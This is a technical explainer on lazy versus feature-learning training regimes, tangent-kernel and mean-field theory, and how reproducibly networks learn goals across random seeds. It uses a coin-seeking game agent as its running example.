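# Training regime and the predictability of a model's learned values

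## What training regimes are and what it means to predict a model's values

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs suit a task. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate quantities that researchers call features or representations. In an image network, for example, a feature might be a number that grows when an edge is present. Training can get the outputs right while leaving the features almost as they were at the start, or it can rebuild them for the task. Researchers call these two training regimes *lazy training* and *feature learning* (or *rich training*).

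The distinction comes from the mathematics of very large networks, but it bears on a practical problem. Developers want to know what a model will tend to pursue before they finish training it, and they want the answer to hold when they train it again. Lazy networks are far easier to analyse and may also be easier to forecast, but "easier to forecast" can mean several things that need separate names.

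### Gradient descent, starting weights and seeds

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a training run: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, a loss (a number that measures how badly the network does on the data) and a rule for updating the weights. The standard rule is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

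θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the set of all the weights, t is the step number, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, the program estimates the gradient at each step from a small random selection of examples, called a mini-batch.

Before training begins, the program usually draws each weight at random from a bell curve of chosen width. Randomness keeps the neurons in a layer from remaining copies of one another, as they would if they all started with identical weights and so received identical updates.

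A *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs of the same recipe with the same seed produce the same network, apart from rounding differences between machines. Changing the seed leaves everything the developer chose on purpose the same, but training starts from different weights and follows a different path. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the loss surface of a deep network has a vast number of valleys and saddles. Two runs can therefore end with equally low loss but quite different weights. This is often harmless, because different weights can compute nearly the same function. But the training loss measures the functions only on the training data, so equally low loss doesn't guarantee that they behave alike on other inputs.

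### The straight-line approximation

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, introduced the term lazy training by way of a comparison. Take a network and build a simplified twin, replacing the function with its straight-line approximation around the starting weights. Train both. They always move together at first, just as a curve and its tangent agree near the point where they touch. Training is lazy when they stay together to the end. In symbols, the twin is the first-order expansion of the network:

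f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here x is an input, θ₀ is the starting weights, and ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how strongly the output on x responds to each weight at the start. The expansion drops the terms that contain squares and products of the weight changes. Everything on the right-hand side except θ is fixed before the first training step. The starting responses therefore act as a fixed set of features, and training changes only how much each contributes to the output. The approximation is linear in the weights, but it can be as nonlinear in x as the original network.

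From the same responses comes the *tangent kernel*, a measure of how similar two inputs are to the network:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

A large positive similarity between x and x′ means that a training step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. In lazy training these similarities stay fixed, so for squared-error loss with small steps, a known formula gives the final function.

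A network can learn while its weights hardly move because each output depends on an enormous number of weights, and tiny changes that push it in the same direction add up. Simon and colleagues compare the regimes to how a material bends. A small force deforms the material proportionally and leaves its atomic structure intact, while a larger force deforms it out of proportion and changes that structure.

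In feature learning, the approximation no longer holds. The weights change enough to alter the responses themselves, so the network ends up with features it did not start with. One can still compute the tangent kernel at any moment, but it moves away from its initial value. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as feature learning. Simon and colleagues give the agreed minimum, which is that the hidden neurons' activity on a given input must change from its initial value.

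They also reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows both regimes in one small network. A "teacher" network with three neurons labels points in a plane, and a "student" network with 200 neurons is trained to match those labels. A constant α multiplies the student's output. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow and rotate until they cluster along the directions of the teacher's weights, so the student recovers the structure that produced the data. With α = 30, the loss also falls, but the weights barely change from their initial values.

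Some networks perform better in the lazy regime, and others perform worse. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, did worse as they became lazier. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) found that plain fully connected networks generally did better when lazy.

### The dial between the regimes

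Geiger and colleagues explain why multiplying a network's output by a large constant α keeps the network close to its linear approximation during training. They subtract the network's initial output, so that the predictor starts at zero, and train α times the difference. To fit labels of ordinary size, this product has to change by about 1, so the network's output and weights each have to change by only about 1/α. When α is large, that change is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. For a fixed training time, Chizat and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/α on how far the weights move and a smaller bound, of order 1/α², on the gap between them and the weights of the linearized model.

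Large α therefore means lazy. Many later papers turn a different knob, the *feature-learning strength* γ, which runs in the opposite direction. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, relate the two by

α = 1 / (γ√N)

where N is the width of the network, the number of neurons in a layer. Values of γ far below 1 give lazy training and values around 1 give rich training. Far above 1 lies a range they call ultra-rich, where the loss sits on a long plateau before it drops.

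The √N matters when comparing networks of different widths. If α stays at 1, widening the network from 100 neurons to 10,000 lowers γ from 0.1 to 0.01, making the network lazier. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, warns that experimenters who fix α and vary the width move along the scale without intending to. The *maximal update parameterization* (μP), a rule for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width, avoids this problem by letting γ set the strength of feature learning regardless of width. Geiger and colleagues varied α over eleven orders of magnitude at several widths and found the boundary between the regimes at an α proportional to 1/√N, which corresponds to about the same γ each time.

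Karkada also explains why one parameter is enough to set the regime. A three-layer linear network has nine quantities to choose. Requiring training to be stable and useful fixes six, and keeping the hidden activity at an ordinary size fixes two more. The last is how much a training step changes the hidden activity. If that change grows with width N as N^r, then r can range from 0 (lazy) to 1/2 (μP), and the leading term that the straight-line approximation drops has a size of about N^(2r−1). For every r below 1/2, this term shrinks to zero as the network widens, so the switch between regimes is sharp at infinite width. Real networks pass from one regime to the other smoothly, but not necessarily evenly. In the experiments of *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), features barely changed below a certain γ and changed steeply above it.

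Other choices also shift the regime, including the size of the starting weights and the learning rate. Changing γ alone is a poor test because the best learning rate depends on γ. Atanasov and colleagues found that, for a network of L layers, the best learning rate grows as γ² in the lazy range and as γ^(2/L) in the ultra-rich range. An experimenter who changed γ but not the learning rate could easily mistake a badly tuned run for an effect of the regime.

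### Two measurements, and how they go wrong

A researcher who did not set the dial, or who wants to check it, can compare the network before and after training. Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2023), in *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, use both of the common measurements. One is the distance that the weights have moved, the square root of the summed squared changes:

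‖ΔW‖ = ‖W_final − W_start‖

The other is tangent kernel alignment. Compute the kernel for every pair of inputs in a batch, which gives a square table of numbers, once before training and once after. Then take

KA = Tr(K_final K_start) / (‖K_final‖ ‖K_start‖)

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table read as one long list. A value of 1 means that the kernel has changed only in overall scale, if at all. A lower value means that it has rotated, changing which inputs resemble which. A short distance and an alignment near 1 suggest lazy training.

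Liu and colleagues call this *effective* laziness because it describes what happened in training, not what the setup allowed. If a network set up for rich training is given a task that requires little change, its kernel will hardly rotate. They also compare only networks of the same width, since both measurements can depend on it.

A worse problem is that training can appear rich even when the network learns nothing. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, trained a network on handwritten digits with a negligible learning rate and heavy weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. After 200 passes through the data, its accuracy was still about 10 per cent, no better than chance. Yet the weights had shrunk almost to nothing, and the similarity between the starting and final kernels had fallen from 1.0 to 0.20. (They used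 a kernel of last-layer features, which takes less computation than the tangent kernel.) These changes would usually be read as signs of very rich training.

Measuring a network's training regime is also difficult in milder settings. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) found that the raw size of the kernel's change mostly followed the raw movement of the weights, while a normalized version stayed nearly flat across the whole range of α. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trained networks at five known levels of richness. Weight movement and the kernel's alignment with the labels both put some levels in the wrong order, and test accuracy did not distinguish the levels at all.

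In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) conclude that one scale is too coarse, because networks can reorganize their features in several distinct ways that all count as rich. They prefer to measure how easily a flat boundary separates the neural activity for different classes. These objections don't undermine the use of γ as an experimental control, because an experimenter who sets γ knows its value. Calling a network "lazy" is less reliable when its makers never set γ, particularly if the label is based only on how far the weights moved.

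### What counts as a learned value

A training regime is how a network is trained. A *learned value* is the trained model's stable tendency to favour some outcomes over others, as shown by its choices, including those in situations that were not part of training. The term implies nothing about feelings or awareness.

Suppose an agent, a network that picks the moves in a video game, earns a reward for reaching a coin, and the coin is at the far end of every training level. An agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end of the level make the same moves and collect the same reward, so the training record doesn't show which tendency an agent has learned. To tell them apart, someone has to move the coin, for example halfway along the level and off the direct route, so that the two tendencies lead to different moves. Real agents trained this way have often run straight past the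 moved coin.

A single level is little evidence of what the agent prefers, because it may have missed the coin through lack of skill. The tester needs to run many levels and check that the agent still clears the obstacles and reaches the end. Even then, the agent may have learned a goal other than "go to the end", such as "keep moving right", and the tester could tell these two apart only with a level that ends on the left.

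Nam and colleagues compared the regimes directly in image classifiers, which can face the same kind of ambiguity. They encoded the correct answer in the first ten pixels of each training image, so that either the code or the picture was enough to classify it. In the test images the code was random. A network trained in full, which is the richer regime, came to rely on the code and did badly on the test. A network in which only the last layer was trained, so that its features could not change, relied on the whole picture and did better. The regime therefore determined which of two equally good cues the network used, and how well it performed off-distribution. The result is not evidence about values, since a classifier does not choose between outcomes.

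### Four questions about prediction

Someone who asks whether a model's values are predictable could be asking any of these:

- Do runs with different seeds agree? Train twenty coin agents from twenty seeds, move the coin, and count how many go for it. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measure this sort of spread as the standard deviation of the error on unfamiliar inputs, among networks that all reached the same training loss.
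- Do small and large models agree? Small ones are cheap to train, so agreement would let a developer learn about an expensive model from an inexpensive one.
- Could anyone have forecast the result before the run, from theory, from the data or from earlier runs?
- Does a chosen intervention move the value in the intended direction? A developer might scatter the coin at random in a tenth of the training levels and see whether the agents take to chasing it.

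The answers can easily differ. If all twenty agents run past the moved coin, the result is perfectly reproducible, even if nobody forecast it. If the developer then starts a twenty-first run, it is easy to forecast that the new agent will do the same, and the forecast is almost certainly right. But it is no comfort to the developer, who wanted an agent that fetches coins.

Let p be the chance that a run yields a coin-seeker. Two independent runs then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 whether p is 0.9 or 0.1, because agreement depends on how far p is from 0.5, not on which outcome is more likely. At p = 0.5, agreement falls to 0.5, though a developer who knows p can still forecast the share of coin-seekers among a thousand runs. Steering training toward the wanted goal can even make the outcome less reproducible. An intervention that raises p from 0.1 to 0.6 makes coin-seekers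 much more likely but lowers agreement from 0.82 to 0.52.

### Path dependence

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They use the term *path dependence* for how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details and course of its training. When path dependence is high, a small change in the training procedure can greatly change how the final model generalizes, including how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Many different procedures produce much the same model when path dependence is low.

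Predictability involves two kinds of consistency. Consistency over time is how well we can predict the finished model from the half-trained one, and consistency between runs is how well we can predict one finished model from another trained in a slightly different run. Suppose a coin agent heads for the end of the level halfway through training and still does so when training stops. It is consistent over time, even if the agent from the next seed chases the coin. Alternatively, ten agents might all head for the end until late in training and then all switch to the coin. Those runs are consistent with one another, but inspecting any of them at the halfway mark would have given a misleading picture of the finished agent.

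A training process might be consistent over time, so that early habits stick, and consistent across runs, so that separate runs converge. It might also have only one kind of consistency, or neither. Which of these is true affects when an intervention is worth making, since an early one is useful only if its effect lasts. A single axis, running from early habits that stick and runs that diverge to late upheavals and runs that converge, would assume that one kind of consistency comes at the expense of the other, which is a hypothesis.

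## Theory of lazy training: which parts of the outcome are fixed in advance

For a lazy network, a formula gives the result of training in advance from the training data, the tangent kernel and the function the network computes before training. The data are the same for every seed, and so is the kernel in a very wide network. The untrained function varies with the seed, and at infinite width this is the only reason fully trained lazy networks differ.

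### From a fixed kernel to a formula

Take training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with target outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and let the loss be half the summed squared error. If the steps are very small, the weights move almost continuously, at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The output on any input x, inside or outside the training set, then changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first expression produces inner products of gradients, which are the tangent kernel:

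df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

So every training point that the network still gets wrong changes the output at x in proportion to its similarity to x. This holds for any network if K is the kernel at that moment. In lazy training, K also keeps its starting value, which makes the equation solvable.

Write X for the list of training inputs, K(X,X) for the n-by-n table of their similarities, and K(x,X) for the row of similarities between x and each of them. The list of training errors, r = f(X) − y, obeys dr/dt = −K(X,X) r, so it decays exponentially. If K(X,X) has an inverse, every error goes to zero. Adding up the pushes that x receives along the way gives the final prediction:

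f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the untrained network. If f₀ is zero, this is kernel regression, an older statistical method whose predictions are weighted sums of the training targets.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that as the layers widen, K approaches a single limit for all seeds and stays there during training. The limit depends only on the network's depth, its activation function (the nonlinear function each neuron applies) and the variance of the starting weights. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that below a certain learning rate, the gap between a network of width N and its straight-line twin stays of order 1/√N throughout training.

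In this idealized setting, the order of the training examples doesn't affect the end point. Every update is a combination of the same n fixed gradients, so any run that reaches zero error ends at the weights closest to the start that fit the data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, also proved that a broad class of losses leads to the same final function. They trained a network twice from the same start, once on squared errors and once on fourth powers of errors, and the two curves overlapped at both the training and test points. Their proof excludes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because it reaches zero only as the weights go to infinity.

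### Eigenmodes and the order of learning

Suppose two training points each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.9 to each other. A step that raises the output on one raises the output on the other almost as much. If both outputs are too low, the updates from the two points reinforce each other, but if one is too low and the other too high, the updates nearly cancel. The network therefore quickly learns what the two labels have in common and slowly learns how they differ.

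Eigenvectors make this exact. An eigenvector of K(X,X) is a pattern of numbers over the training set that the table only rescales:

K(X,X) uᵢ = λᵢ uᵢ

The scaling factor λᵢ is the eigenvalue of the eigenvector uᵢ. In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.1. The error along each eigenvector shrinks independently, as exp(−λᵢt), so the part of the error that the two inputs share decays 19 times as fast as the part that differs between them. The eigenvectors, together with their extensions to new inputs, are the kernel's eigenmodes.

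The eigenvalues can be more widely spread for real data. Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 for 512 handwritten digits. The first mode was nearly constant across the digits, so it corresponds to the overall level of the output. An error in that level halves in about 15 units of training time, while an error along the second mode takes about 640 units to halve.

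A run that stops early still carries much of its untrained function along the slow modes, so two seeds can differ noticeably even on the training examples. Because these modes are learned slowly, a lazy network is also slow to separate two situations that are similar under the kernel but call for different actions.

The kernel's eigenmodes predict how difficult a task will be for an ordinary network better than they predict its accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, relabelled a standard set of small photographs according to the sign of one eigenmode at a time, then trained several architectures and their linearized versions. Both did worse as the eigenvalue fell, and the ordinary networks needed more steps and their weights moved further. But the linearized versions were much more accurate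 on these tasks. On another family of tasks, in which a flat boundary separated the classes, the ordinary networks were clearly more accurate, though the kernel again ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty.

### What remains of the untrained network

Separating the targets from f₀ in the final formula gives

f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ f₀(X)]

At infinite width, the first term is the same for every seed, while the bracket varies randomly between seeds. The bracket is the untrained function minus the best estimate of it that kernel regression gives from its values at the training inputs. That estimate is exact at the training inputs, so the bracket is zero there and generally nonzero elsewhere.

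Making the network wider doesn't remove the randomness in its output before training. That output is a sum of many small random contributions, and under the scaling that produces lazy training, the sum stays roughly the same size at any width. Across seeds, the output follows a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of inputs have a joint bell-curve distribution. Although the output averages to zero over seeds, no single network outputs zero on every input.

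The smallest case has one training point, x₁, with label 1. Let every input have similarity 1 to itself and similarity k to x₁. For simplicity, let the starting outputs have a covariance equal to the kernel. The prediction at a test point is then

f(x) = f₀(x) + k (1 − f₀(x₁))

The output's mean across seeds is k, and its variance is 1 + k² − 2k² = 1 − k². If the sign of the output decides an action, the bell curve also gives the share of seeds that take the opposite action from the one trained at x₁.

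| Similarity to the training point | Mean output | Variance across seeds | Seeds with a negative output | Chance that two seeds agree in sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 2% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 28% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

These networks all fit the training point perfectly, but they disagree more on test inputs that resemble it less, so lazy training alone doesn't make off-distribution behaviour reproducible. Cancelling f₀ reduces the disagreement from 0.19 and 0.75 to zero, and every seed then outputs exactly k.

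The spread shows up in real networks. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on 128 images and tested them on blends of two training images from different classes. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the formula throughout training. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points and found a similar spread at both widths.

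It would be a mistake to call these runs unpredictable. Once the seed is chosen, f₀ and K can be computed from the starting weights, and the formula gives that run's outcome in advance. The obstacle is cost, because the table K(X,X) has n² entries. A forecaster who doesn't know the seed can give only the mean and the spread. (In fine-tuning, f₀ would be the pretrained model, which every run can share.)

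f₀ is simple to cancel. Geiger and colleagues subtracted the initial output. Zhang and colleagues train two copies of the network together from identical weights and use their difference, divided by √2, as the output. The difference starts at zero, and the kernel is unchanged. On Boston house prices, with 400 training and 106 test examples, the method gave a much smaller test error than ordinary initialization. It also sped up training and improved accuracy on handwritten digits in a network outside the lazy regime.

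Many theoretical results depend on this trick. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, point out that earlier proofs of good generalization used a mirrored start, while practitioners generally don't. They prove that with an ordinary start, the error of an infinitely wide lazy network can fall no faster than about n^(−3/(d+3)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension, even if the target function is very smooth. This is because f₀ is rough, so determining it accurately takes many examples. For d = 784, the number of pixels in a standard handwritten-digit image, halving the error at that rate would take about 2²⁶² times as much data. Real networks learn digits from a few thousand examples, so Chen and colleagues conclude that kernel theory may not fully explain their performance.

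The spread across seeds also isn't, in general, a Bayesian measure of uncertainty. In the one-point example, the variance 1 − k² equals the Bayesian posterior variance given the label, but only because the starting covariance was set equal to the kernel. The two generally differ, and Lee and colleagues show that the spread then doesn't correspond to the posterior of any probabilistic model. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) modifies the individual networks so that the ensemble approximates a Bayesian posterior.

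### Noise in the kernel itself

With f₀ cancelled, infinitely wide lazy networks all make the same predictions. Finite-width networks still differ slightly, because each seed gives a slightly different kernel. In the one-point example, if a seed's kernel gives a similarity of 0.52 instead of 0.50, the network outputs 0.52 instead of 0.50. With N neurons per layer, deviations from the infinite-width limit are of order 1/√N, so their variance falls as 1/N. Going from 100 to 10,000 neurons per layer makes the deviations about ten times smaller.

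Geiger and colleagues measured the effect by training 20 networks at each setting on images of clothing, with the initial output subtracted. In the lazy regime, the variance of the trained output fell in proportion to 1/width. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) argues that wider networks generalize better largely because their outputs vary less. Averaging an ensemble of moderately sized networks gives nearly the same benefit. It also reduces what is left of f₀, since that part has mean zero. Averaging ten networks would cut the 0.75 in the table to 0.075.

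Forecasts for a particular finite network are better when they use its own kernel, measured at initialization, instead of the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues found that the kernel moved by roughly 1/N during training, much less than its initial deviation of 1/√N from the infinite-width kernel. Most of the deviation is therefore present and measurable before the first training step.

Whether a network is wide enough for lazy training depends on its depth. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks with d layers of n neurons and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. They proved that the mean square of K(x,x), divided by its squared mean, grows like exp(5d/n), up to constant factors. That expression is about 1.05 for 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and about 12 for 100 layers of 200.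 If depth and width grow together, the kernel stays random however large the network gets, and it also changes during training. In the experiments in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020), some initial weight scales kept the kernel nearly deterministic at any depth, while with others its randomness depended on the ratio of depth to width.

In one direct test, the kernel formula matched trained networks poorly. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, generated artificial data from a tangent kernel and compared kernel regression with trained networks 10,000 neurons wide. Over 50 trials, the typical error was about 0.2 for the networks and about 0.06 for the matching kernels. Adding a second layer reduced the networks' error by about 7 per cent but barely reduced it for most of the kernels. The tested formula has no f₀ term, so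 some of the gap may come from the networks' untrained functions rather than from a failure of the linear approximation. Still, a width of 10,000 evidently doesn't guarantee that the simple version of the formula will be accurate.

### The kernel as a prior over goals

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post from a training programme for alignment researchers, examines whether the same mathematics could forecast which goal an agent will learn. It starts from the coin agent. Coin-seeking and end-seeking both fit the agent's training data, so the choice depends on which functions the network favours before it sees any data, a preference statisticians call a prior. The post aims for a more precise description of this prior than "networks prefer simple functions", because ordinary notions of simplicity mislead. For example, the parity function, which reports whether a string contains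 an odd number of ones, takes one line of code but is hard for a network to learn.

The kernel supplies a prior with an explicit formula. Treat the labels on any set of inputs as a draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance is K. The log-probability of a full list of labels y is then

log p(y) = −½ Σᵢ (uᵢ · y)² / λᵢ + constant

Labels built from modes with large eigenvalues are much more probable than labels that need modes with small ones. Behaviour on new inputs can be forecast by keeping the training labels fixed, trying different labels on the new inputs, and finding which full list scores highest. For two inputs with similarity 0.9, equal labels score −0.53 and opposite labels score −10, so equal labels are about 13,000 times as probable.

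For the coin agent, one would list the training levels and some levels where the coin has moved, then compare the score of the coin-seeker's moves with that of the end-seeker's. Neither the post nor its comments include this comparison. The derivation also assumes a fixed set of inputs with target outputs, while an agent trained by reward gathers its own data during training. The post is therefore a proposal about values, and the experiments behind it concern ordinary function fitting.

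Its authors acknowledge that the result doesn't yet have much bearing on alignment. The modes they plotted, for inputs spread evenly along a line, were mostly sine waves, and they saw no way to use sine waves to express questions such as whether a network is deceptive. A commenter suggested that realistic problems would have quite different modes. One author replied that the modes depend on the inputs and not on the target function. The commenter then traced the sine waves to a symmetry, since shifting all the inputs along the line leaves the problem unchanged. More realistic inputs might well give more interesting modes, but someone would still have to work out which combinations of them amount to deception. The kernel can forecast the output on any given input, but this is less helpful to someone who doesn't know which inputs would reveal the problem.

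In the comments, a reader asked why f₀ had disappeared from the derivation, and an author answered that it is zero at infinite width because its distribution is symmetric around zero. Its average over seeds is zero, but its value for any one network generally is not, as Jacot and colleagues had shown. The prior in the post therefore gives the mean outcome but not the spread across seeds. In another exchange, an author described training a small network on five points and checking whether the kernel would predict two odd bumps in the resulting curve. At one bump the kernel favoured a far taller spike than the network had produced, and at the other it pointed in the wrong direction. The author suspected a mistake in the code or in the theory as they had understood it, so the failed check is only weak evidence against the kernel.

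### Whether a kernel can learn features

The longest dispute under the post was over whether a theory of generalization has to explain feature learning. One side argued that it doesn't. If updating some prior on the data reproduced the way networks generalize, that would be a good theory even if it didn't describe the neurons in between. Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that weights every computer program by its length, learns no features and is still extremely powerful. On this view, the kernel may be a rough approximation to a better prior.

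The opposing commenter replied that researchers can look inside a network and find neurons that have learned to detect curves or dogs' noses, and that these evidently help with the task. Pretraining on a related task also works, which would be a strange coincidence if learned features were useless within a single task. Any prior accurate enough to match real networks would then have to account for feature learning, at least implicitly.

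The case against the kernel limit itself is that the network's internals change so little. In a very wide lazy network, no single neuron changes appreciably, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist before training. Because the kernel never changes, training on a first task can affect learning on a second only by replacing f₀ with a different starting function. This helps if the old outputs happen to be close to the new targets, but hurts if the second task uses the same features with reversed labels.

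One reply from defenders of the kernel is that single neurons are the wrong place to look for change, because interpretability researchers often find features in combinations of neurons. Jacot and colleagues note that the hidden activations change significantly as a group, even though each one barely moves, and that this is how the lower layers contribute to learning. This corrects the claim that nothing inside the network changes, but the collective change doesn't help with transfer to new tasks, because the similarities between inputs are the same after training as before.

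Another reply is that a big enough random network may already contain the features it needs. Some experiments support this, having found untrained subnetworks that perform as well as fully trained networks. But a lazy network can't pick out the useful part. If a feature contributes little to the starting kernel, the functions that depend on it have small eigenvalues, and learning them takes a lot of training and data.

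Performance results are mixed. Kernels come close to networks on many simple tasks and sometimes beat them, but the convolutional networks that Chizat and colleagues tested got worse as they became lazier. For predicting goals, it matters more whether the starting kernel already distinguishes between the two candidate goals. If levels with a moved coin differ strongly from the training levels under that kernel, the formula could predict the agent's choice. If the agent comes to represent the coin only during training, the starting kernel isn't enough to predict what it will do. Wide networks need not be lazy, since features keep changing at any width under the μP scaling that Karkada describes.

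## Theory of feature learning: when separate runs reach the same result

Wide lazy networks give different results across seeds because their untrained function f₀ remains part of the trained function. Feature learning requires a different scaling of the output, under which f₀ shrinks towards zero as the network widens. At infinite width, every set of starting weights then leads to the same trained function. The proof holds the data and the training time fixed while the width grows. It is much less informative about tasks where learning is delayed because it depends on a few neurons that happen to start with favourable weights.

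### A network as an average over neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and an output weight aᵢ, and φ is the activation function. The network's output is an average over its N neurons. Mean-field theory describes how this average behaves as N grows. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) is one of the papers that brought the approach to neural networks.

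Lazy training uses the same formula with 1/√N in front, which keeps the initial output at about 1 whatever the width. Dividing by N instead makes the initial output √N times smaller, about 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000.

Feature learning requires this small initial output. In Karkada's derivation, training must move the output by about the size of the error in every regime. This movement depends on how much the hidden layer changes and on the size of the output weights, so a larger hidden change requires smaller output weights, which also make the initial output smaller. If the hidden change scales as N^r, the initial output scales as N^(−r), which is order 1 for lazy training (r = 0) and 1/√N for μP (r = 1/2).

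In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved that if training is stable and changes the network's output, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The result holds for a broad family of scaling rules and for networks of any depth. Whenever the limit learns features, the network's initial output goes to zero as width grows.

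### Why every seed has the same limit

Gradient descent moves each neuron according to its own weights and the network's current errors. The other neurons affect it only through those errors, which depend on the average over all of them. So if ρ is the distribution of neurons over possible weights, a neuron with weights w (now including its output weight) moves at some velocity v(w; ρ). The distribution then follows the equation that *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) uses:

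∂ρ/∂t = −∇ · (ρ v(w; ρ))

This is the law for a fluid that flows without gaining or losing material. It contains no randomness.

The seed determines which N starting neurons the network draws from the initial distribution. A small sample can be unrepresentative. An infinitely large sample matches the distribution exactly, so the network makes the same errors for every seed, and those errors change the distribution in the same way. The average over neurons is therefore the same for every seed, even though each individual neuron is still random.

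The agreement holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. In the lazy limit, by contrast, runs with different seeds produce the same outputs on the training points but generally different outputs elsewhere.

For one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling, and it extends the same behaviour to deep networks. Yang and Hu show that the trained function becomes deterministic in any feature-learning limit. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, tested a related prediction about internal features. They trained recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, to produce a cosine wave after a single input pulse. The wider the network, the closer the similarities between its hidden activity at different times came to a single predicted pattern.

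These theorems remove the randomness in the starting weights, but not in the order of the training data. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) includes each step's mini-batch in its equations for the limit, so a different sequence can give a different limiting function. If the steps are very small, each neuron in effect responds to an average over the data, and the order matters little. But rich training has no general counterpart to the result that data order does not change where lazy training ends.

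### How far finite networks stray from the limit

The one-point example from the lazy theory, where the label is 1 and the test point has similarity k to the training point, shows what changes at finite width. Let the neurons be linear, so that φ(z) = z, let the inputs have length 1, and draw all the weights from a standard bell curve. Dividing the output by γ sets the feature-learning strength:

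f(x) = (1/(γN)) Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ · x)

With small steps, the training equations have an exact solution. The test output has mean k, as before, and to leading order its variance across seeds is

(1 − k²) √(1 + γ²) / (γ² N)

Setting γ = 1/√N gives lazy scaling, and for large N the variance is 1 − k², as in the lazy limit. If γ stays fixed, the variance falls as 1/N. The table gives the variance for 100 neurons and a similarity of 0.5.

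| Feature-learning strength γ | Variance with f₀ left in | Variance with f₀ subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (lazy scaling at this width) | 0.75 | 0.0019 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.00075 | 0.00048 |

Most of the improvement between the first two rows comes from the smaller f₀, and a lazy network can get that part by subtracting its initial output. The last column shows a separate benefit of feature learning, which comes from the kernel.

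In this example, the kernel K at the training point and the output f there obey a simple rule throughout training:

K² − 4γ²f² = constant

A typical seed starts with K near 2 and f near 0, and every seed ends with f = 1. Training therefore adds about 4γ² to K² for each seed. If a seed's kernel starts 10 per cent larger than typical, it ends about 5 per cent larger when γ = 1 and 0.1 per cent larger when γ = 10. The kernel grows mainly in the direction of the target, by nearly the same amount in every run. The random part of the similarity between the training and test points also grows, but more slowly, so it has less effect on the final prediction.

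Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, derive the leading finite-width corrections to the infinite-width theory for nonlinear and deeper networks. In one experiment, they trained 1,000 networks, each with 256 neurons, on a single point and measured their outputs at a test point whose similarity to the training point was 0.5. The spread of these outputs grew during training but was smaller at the end when γ was larger. The squared deviations from the infinite-width theory fell as 1/N, where N is the width.

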